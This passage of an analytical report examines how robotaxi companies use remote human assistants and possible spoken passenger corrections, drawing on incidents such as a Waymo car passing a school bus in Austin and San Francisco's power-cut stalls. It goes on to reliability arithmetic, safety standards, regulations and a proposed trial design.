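| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | No | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No | Up to 333 |
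| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car | Up to 16 km/h, as a last resort | No figure given |

Waymo's creeping tool moves the car at about 3 kilometres an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. This is close to remote driving, although the company doesn't call it that. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to the senator.

### Buttons and paths in place of conversation

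These exchanges are much narrower than the conversations in *DOROTHIE*, where people could describe a friend's house, question a turn or change their minds. Waymo describes its exchanges as mainly questions and answers, and the stronger forms of advice are suggested lanes or paths. None of the companies' letters describes a human assistant typing or speaking a free-form sentence for the driving software to interpret.

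Drawing a path on a picture of the road avoids several problems with language corrections. The software doesn't have to interpret words like "it" or "over there", and nobody can mishear the instruction. This also fits the evidence from Colley and colleagues, whose participants guided cars best when they chose from paths the software offered.

The drawback is that the car's questions largely determine the topic. An assistant asked a yes-or-no question about cones may notice something more important in the video, such as a worker waving the car back. The assistant could report this at once in their own words, but with a fixed set of replies they have to find one that produces the right behaviour, for instance by marking the lane as closed.

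Sometimes people start the exchange after something has gone wrong. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The student had minor injuries. The car had stopped, so a few more seconds made little difference to the driving.

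### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A more senior team, based only in the United States, handles collisions and contact with the police.

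The delays in the table cover only the time a message takes to travel. The time from a Waymo car's request to the assistant's advice, including the time the assistant takes to look and respond, averages "a matter of seconds". Waymo gives no exact figure. It accepts that remote assistance isn't meant to help a car avoid a collision.

Waymo also writes that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an assistant answers. This helps explain how so few people can serve so many cars, but outsiders can't check the claim. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often assistants step in.

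At Motional, about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, a category that would include a fallen tree. Better lane changing and obstacle avoidance have since reduced the share to about 6 per cent. Because these are shares rather than totals, growth in other kinds of request may explain part of the drop, but Motional's figures suggest that software takes over finding a way round obstacles before it takes over other parts of the job.

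### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is also preliminary, describes what happened next.

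The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and so did a vehicle behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The car was behaving correctly until it received the advice. If the assistant had not replied, the car might have stayed where it was until the bus pulled in its stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No". Senator Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered old pictures. The first explanation seems unlikely because the assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's assistants without US licences work abroad. The second also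 seems unlikely because the bus was standing still. Human error is at least as plausible. Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and handling time, so some may answer too quickly.

The senator's office also argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It does, but mainly when the advice concerns something the car could not determine itself. A car can reject a path that runs through a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin, the car requested help because its software was uncertain about the bus, so it had no firm conclusion to check the answer against. The lane ahead was probably also clear, in which case a collision check would have found no problem.

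A car could therefore require more evidence for an answer that lets it proceed than for one that tells it to wait. If its cameras still show something like a flashing red light, the car could ask a second assistant. It could also tell the first assistant what it is about to do, for example "I will now pass the bus", which would give that assistant a chance to notice the mistake. Either step would add a few seconds to a stop that is already safe.

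Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the company has remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. The Austin case gives his view some support, because the assistant did not steer or brake but determined with one word whether the car moved.

It is unclear how often assistants make such mistakes. The senator asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance was involved. Motional replied that it had had none, and Waymo treated the information as confidential. The software has also had trouble with school buses. The Austin school district had reported several illegal passes since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The assistant's wrong answer came a month after the recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating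 another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that investigators are examining another pass on 25 March.

### Many cars asking at once

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

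Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, gives the order of events:

- From noon, some signals were out, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, and assistants took longer to reply. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions and added to the congestion.
- At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or bring them back to the depot.

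Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and counted as needing outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually continued by itself. In the rest, people had to collect the car. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as those at dark signals.

San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports in its account of a March 2026 city hearing that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The authority also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops rather than the number of cars.

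A shortage of assistants may not be the whole explanation. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If all the crossings took place between noon and 6 pm, the average was about 20 a minute. Even if every crossing had taken a minute of an assistant's time, 20 assistants could have kept up on average, and Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. But the requests came in what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike", and only assistants certified for a given type of question can answer it. This estimate is rough because the filing does not give the number on duty that evening.

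Remote assistance is cheap because cars in different places normally get stuck at different times. A power cut, a flood or an earthquake can leave many cars stuck at once. Waiting for help then does more harm, because dozens of stopped cars can block the streets that fire engines need, while a single car stopped at a junction for two minutes is a nuisance. A stop that is safe for the car's passengers and the people beside it may still endanger someone across town who is waiting for an ambulance.

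Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as having no power. With the regional marking, one person can tell every car in the area what assistants previously had to confirm junction by junction. Marking a region is probably the better remedy, because the number of answers no longer grows with the number of cars. But if someone marked the wrong district, every car there would have the same false information.

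The emergency services, whose officers may know which streets must stay clear, also had trouble reaching people at Waymo. Company representatives told the hearing that the surge had slowed answers on the hotline for first responders, and one response to the city took almost an hour.

### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update and resumed freeway rides in late July.

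The problem returned in the autumn. *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* (Popa, 2026) describes two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running cars without a human driver on the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban became public on 17 November. It will last until Waymo shows that its cars detect and respond properly to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

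Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although the order applied only in California. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars kept running on ordinary streets.

Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the entire fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy for it, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software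 recalls covering its robotaxis*.

The DMV's public statement describes what the cars did but doesn't mention remote assistants, and neither do the Waymo statements that Popa quotes. They therefore don't show whether any of the cars requested help before entering the closed lanes. If a car requested help and got bad advice, the company needs better assistants or better questions for the car to send them. If the car never recognised the closure, it would not have requested help, and more assistants would have made no difference.

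Waymo's assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching for mistakes, so a car that makes a mistake with high confidence gets no advice. At freeway speed, even a car that requests help promptly might pass the first cones before the answer arrives. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) raises a similar concern about a shooting in Austin, where the need for intervention was urgent.

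In the incident on Interstate 280, a person was directing traffic without words. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. This gives crews time to clear debris or an accident further on. Most drivers have never learned a rule for this, but they stay back when they see a police car swerving in front of them. The Waymo apparently treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake.

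Hand signals raise a different difficulty because a car may have to keep obeying one that is no longer visible. An officer often raises a hand to stop one line of cars, then turns away to wave on another while the first line waits. A car in the first line has to remember the instruction until the officer cancels it, much as it would have to remember a passenger's request to stay behind a bus until the next junction. Waymo wrote in 2024 that its cars could handle common situations such as a crossing guard directing traffic. The 2026 recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

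Hogan also asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the officer, if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer, or if the detour leads onto a road it isn't allowed to use. A remote assistant could help in all three cases if the car has stopped and an assistant is free. During the San Francisco power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions while requests from the cars were piling up.

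### What passengers and drivers can say

Passengers have a much smaller role than remote assistants. Waymo's passengers can reach its support staff through the car's screen or the phone app, and the staff contact them if a trip is interrupted. Waymo describes this service as help with leaving the car and with other problems during the ride. Its driving software sends questions about the road to the remote assistants, and none of the documents describes it asking a passenger which way to go.

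Motional's assistants can't hear the passenger, because the company gives them no access to microphones or cameras inside the car. This protects privacy, but it also means that a passenger who knows a side street is a dead end has no direct way to tell the assistant choosing the path.

Tesla comes closest to offering spoken correction in a robotaxi. A passenger can ask for help and talk to an operator, who can change the destination, the stops along the way or the car's path. A passenger at the fallen tree could in principle suggest Division Street, and the operator could send the car there. The operator would then interpret the request, a task DriVLMe left to a language model. Tesla doesn't say in its letter whether operators accept such requests, and it gives no wait times.

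The companies' replies are consistent with California's draft rules, which allow a passenger to enter a destination but not to drive. The replies are not a full list of what passengers can do, because the senator asked about remote assistants.

Some privately owned cars, such as those from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, accept spoken driving commands. Owners may also have to supervise the driving software. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, for example, requires constant human supervision despite its name, as Senator Markey's office points out. A supervising driver is responsible for catching a misheard command and can take the wheel to correct it. A robotaxi passenger can't take over, so a command that is acceptable in a supervised car may need a read-back or a separate safety check in a driverless one.

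## What would language correction have to show to count as a safety measure?

To count as a safety measure, language correction would need a known failure rate that is low enough for the hazard it covers. A passenger who talks a stopped car round a fallen tree has done something useful, but one success doesn't establish that rate. Seat belts qualify, even though some people die wearing them, because crash data show how much they reduce the risk. How low the rate must be depends on what happens after a failure. If a stopped car gets no answer, its passenger is usually just late. If a moving car needs an answer to avoid the tree, it will crash without one. The same helper could therefore be reliable enough for the stopped car and far too unreliable for the moving one.

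### Six steps that all have to work

Before a spoken correction can prevent harm, six things have to go right:

1. The car or a person notices the event.
2. The car reaches a person who can help.
3. That person sees the situation correctly.
4. They say the right thing.
5. The driving agent understands them.
6. The car carries out the correction safely.

If each step works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). These figures are illustrative. For the chain to work 99 per cent of the time, each step could fail only about once in 600 attempts. Current systems are well short of that. Liu and colleagues' planner-scheduling system carried out 84 per cent of instructions in simulation. If that figure covers both of the last two steps, a generous reading, and the other four stay at 95 per cent, the chain's success rate falls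 to 68 per cent.

Real failures often share a cause. Fog, for example, can hide an obstacle from the passenger and also make it harder for the car to carry out the correction. The chain would work 95 per cent of the time if all six steps failed on exactly the same occasions, and 70 per cent of the time if no two failures ever coincided. Shared causes can therefore make the chain more reliable than the simple multiplication suggests.

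Shared causes of failure do more harm when they affect both the helper and the car's own software. If a car mishandles one blocked road in 1,000 by itself, a helper who fails 26 per cent of the time, independently of the car, would cut this to about one in 3,800. But if the fog that causes the car's mistakes also makes the helper fail in 80 per cent of those cases, the rate falls only to one in 1,250. A remote assistant who sees the road through the car's cameras is especially prone to this problem.

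So far, the calculation treats a failed correction as no worse than silence. Bad advice can be worse, as it was in Austin, where an assistant's wrong answer sent a stopped car past a school bus. Let h be the share of events in which the car alone would cause harm, r the share of those that help prevents, and w the share of otherwise harmless events that help makes harmful. Help reduces the total harm only if

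h × r > (1 − h) × w

If a car on its own goes wrong in one event in ten and language correction prevents 74 per cent of these failures, correction is worthwhile as long as it causes harm in fewer than about one in 12 of the events the car would have handled correctly. For a car that goes wrong in one event in 1,000, the limit is about one in 1,350. Correction that improves a research prototype could therefore make a mature robotaxi more dangerous.

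### What small trials can show

DriVLMe reached its destination in six of 20 live sessions. The 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates compatible with that result, runs from about 15 to 52 per cent, so the agent might succeed one time in six or half the time. *DriVLMe* calls these drives pilot studies, and they measured whether the car arrived rather than whether it was safe.

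Showing that failures are rare takes many more trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. If even one trial fails, the tester needs considerably more.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
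|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A perfect score in a small test doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. Jev-AD blocked all 23 unsafe requests in its test, but an agent that missed 12 per cent of such requests would still have about a one in 20 chance of blocking all 23. Running the same ten scenes 30 times doesn't make up for a small test, because the 300 runs mainly show how the agent handles those ten scenes.

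Even 300 varied simulator trials would be weak evidence about rare events on real roads if the participants knew what was coming. The people who directed DriVLMe followed a storyboard and had agreed to talk to the car, so they were watching the road and ready to speak. A robotaxi passenger may take hundreds of uneventful rides and be asleep when the tree comes down. Telling participants about the task therefore makes the early steps of the chain look almost perfect. The researchers also choose the obstacles, so a power line behind the tree appears only if one of them thought of it.

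Large robotaxi companies could collect better evidence. Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). If one trip in 1,000 met a blocked road, which is only a guess, the fleet would meet 300 blocked roads in about nine days. The companies have the records to work out how often help fails, but they refused to tell Senator Markey even how often assistants step in.

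### An added layer, or an excuse?

*DriVLMe* argues that dialogue has a crucial role in "ensuring passenger safety, recovering from unexpected situations" and gaining trust. On this view, dialogue is added to a car that can already stop by itself. The passenger or assistant supplies information the software lacks, such as that the heap in the road is only leaves, and the car can still reject a dangerous suggestion. A car that would otherwise stand in the road for an hour gets moving, which also helps anyone stuck behind it.

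One argument against counting language correction as a safety measure is that a company with cheap human help has less reason to fix its software, and may put cars on the road before they are ready. Whether this happens can be tested. If assistance is only an extra layer, the car should meet the required safety standard with the help switched off, and requests per kilometre on the same roads should fall as the software improves. A company that keeps needing as much help on familiar roads would be using people to make up for weak automation.

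Language correction could also shift blame to the passenger. If someone says "It's only leaves, drive on" and the car hits a trunk, the company may blame the instruction. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) offers some protection, because it makes the driving system the operator whenever it is engaged. Traffic citations go to the company that holds the commercial authorisation, so a robotaxi passenger would not receive one. In a privately owned car, they go to the owner, who may well be the person who gave the instruction. A court could still consider the passenger's words in a claim for damages. Accident reports and court cases would show how companies assign responsibility in practice.

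Language correction also introduces new errors, through mishearing, false beliefs or deliberate misuse. This is the w in the inequality above, and only a comparison of the same car with and without language correction can show whether it outweighs the benefit. The case for dialogue is much stronger for a car that has already stopped. For a moving car in an emergency, the sceptics have the better argument until someone produces that comparison.

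### What safety standards ask for

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in those systems, and engineers following it should be able to trace each safety requirement from the hazard to the design and the test that checks it. Liu and colleagues interpret the standard as also encouraging a transparent chain of decisions, and argue that VLAs make compliance harder because a model's actions don't always match the text it writes.

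Regulators have similar concerns about end-to-end systems. At a UN meeting in October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether such systems need requirements of their own, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises documents on vehicle regulation. Japan said it is hard to reproduce a system's behaviour and to find the cause of an accident.

Traceability helps investigators find a mistake but doesn't prevent one. The exchange in Austin was easy to trace because it was only one question and a one-word answer. No electronic part had to malfunction for it to go wrong. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards, which arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways.

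Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, a developer makes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard sets no pass mark for performance, so the developer has to choose one and defend it. For language correction, the argument would need to cover the whole correction process, including human errors such as a passenger misjudging a gap or an assistant answering too quickly.

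California's DMV rules now require a safety case. Its section on remote assistance must explain what triggers a request, how long a response takes and what the assistant can see. It must also give the average and maximum transmission delays and describe the tests that showed the operation could cope with them. This information helps in checking the time budget, but a company could supply all of it without revealing how often its assistants give wrong answers.

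### What the rules require of helpers

California's rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, require remote assistants for test cars to have a driving licence, along with training and certification for each type of request they handle. The DMV has told the legislature that foreign licences count. Assistants must be able to stop the car and keep it stopped, and during a traffic stop they may move it only when an officer directs them to. The company must explain how it sets the number of assistants on duty, but the section on assistants sets no minimum number, no deadline for answering requests and no limit on errors.

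The rules are stricter about emergency officials. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to ensure that an official can reach a suitably informed employee within 30 seconds, by telephone or through a voice link on the car. Within two minutes of an official's message, companies must also direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area. In both cases the official is communicating with the company, where an employee can interpret the words, so neither rule depends on the driving agent understanding free speech.

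Enforcement is less certain. Police can send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule, but the California State Assembly notes that these notices carry no specified penalty. The DMV can also restrict a company's permit, for instance by limiting its fleet size, roads or hours of operation. Companies must also report immobilisations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to collect it or drive it away. A stop that an assistant resolves with advice doesn't count, and neither does a wrong answer that gets the car moving. The reports will therefore show some cases where help failed, but not the failure rate.

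Texas requires less. Companies have needed a state authorisation to run driverless commercial vehicles since 28 May 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). To get one, a company must state in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the driving system fails. It must also give the state a plan that tells emergency services how to contact a "fleet support specialist", who must be available whenever the vehicle is operating. The law's provisions on automated vehicles don't require a licence or training for this specialist, or set a response time. The state can suspend an authorisation if a vehicle endangers the public, so its main check comes after problems appear.

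The United Kingdom has passed its main law on self-driving cars, but much of it is not yet in force. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) lets the government license the operators of journeys on which nobody in the car is responsible for driving, but the official text marks this chapter as prospective, meaning not yet in force. A licensed operator would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Later regulations will set out the details, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The government aims to implement the act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. A separate permit scheme for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

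The UN vehicle forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. They require a driving system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. UN Regulation No. 185, one of these rules, can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month.

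Its treatment of remote help is thin. According to a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a draft circulated before the vote referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only remote termination, which disables the driving system from a distance. In October, the United Kingdom suggested agreeing on definitions first and then perhaps adding a requirement for how a car should perform when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive. Such a requirement would address the second step of the chain, which failed for some of Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

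The forum has gone further on instructions from police and other road-safety officials. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a driving system needs strategies to detect and respond to orders such as to pull over, avoid a particular road or not overtake. These may come through lights, written signs or audio messages. A manufacturer could comply with some orders by having a remote person intervene or letting the official drive. The guidance explains the regulation without adding obligations, and countries were still proposing changes to this passage in the spring.

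### A test that would fit the purpose

A suitable test would compare the same car with and without language correction, on roads that change during the drive. Participants might believe the study is about ride comfort. Most of their rides would be uneventful, and they could read or look at their phones. On some rides, a tree would fall, a crew would close a lane or an officer would block the street. The testers would vary how far ahead of the car these events happened, so that only some left time for a conversation before the car had to brake.

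The speakers should be people who have never worked on such a system. Draft UN guidance similarly asks for test users who reflect the range of people likely to use the car, not only engineers, and encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants. A simulator would be the safest place to start. Later trials could use a closed track, soft obstacles and a hidden safety driver. Researchers would reveal the deception afterwards, as they did in *DOROTHIE*.

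For each event, the testers would decide at random whether the car had to cope alone, stopping and waiting if necessary, or could get help from its passenger. The passenger could speak freely and the car could ask questions. Another group of passengers could instead choose from options on a screen. If they did as well as the passengers who spoke, the benefit would come from human judgement rather than language, and a few buttons might be safer than speech.

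The test has to include some wrong advice. Participants will make mistakes unprompted, but probably too few to measure how the car responds. In one event in five, the testers could mislead the passenger, for example through a message from a friend that a closed street is open. The passenger would then give bad advice sincerely, which is harder for the car to detect than an absurd command. For remote assistants, a company could slip recorded scenes with known answers into the normal queue, much as airports test X-ray screeners with images of fake weapons.

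Testers should mainly measure harm, including collisions, near misses, traffic offences and time spent blocking a lane or an emergency vehicle. If they left out time spent blocking a lane, a car that never moved would get a perfect score. They should separately score whether the passenger got what they asked for. They should also record which of the six steps failed, since a faster model won't help if passengers aren't looking up.

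The number of events needed depends on how often harm occurs without help. If it occurs in 10 per cent of events without help and 5 per cent with it, about 430 events in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, each group needs about 4,700 events. That is probably too many for a study with volunteers, but a robotaxi company could run one with its own fleet, for instance by randomly sending some questions from stopped cars to two assistants instead of one.

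Before the first ride, the testers should also set a limit for harm caused by wrong advice. To show with 95 per cent confidence that wrong advice leads the car to cause harm less than 1 per cent of the time, they would need 299 events with wrong advice and no harm. If the advice is wrong in one event in five, they would need about 1,500 events with help available.
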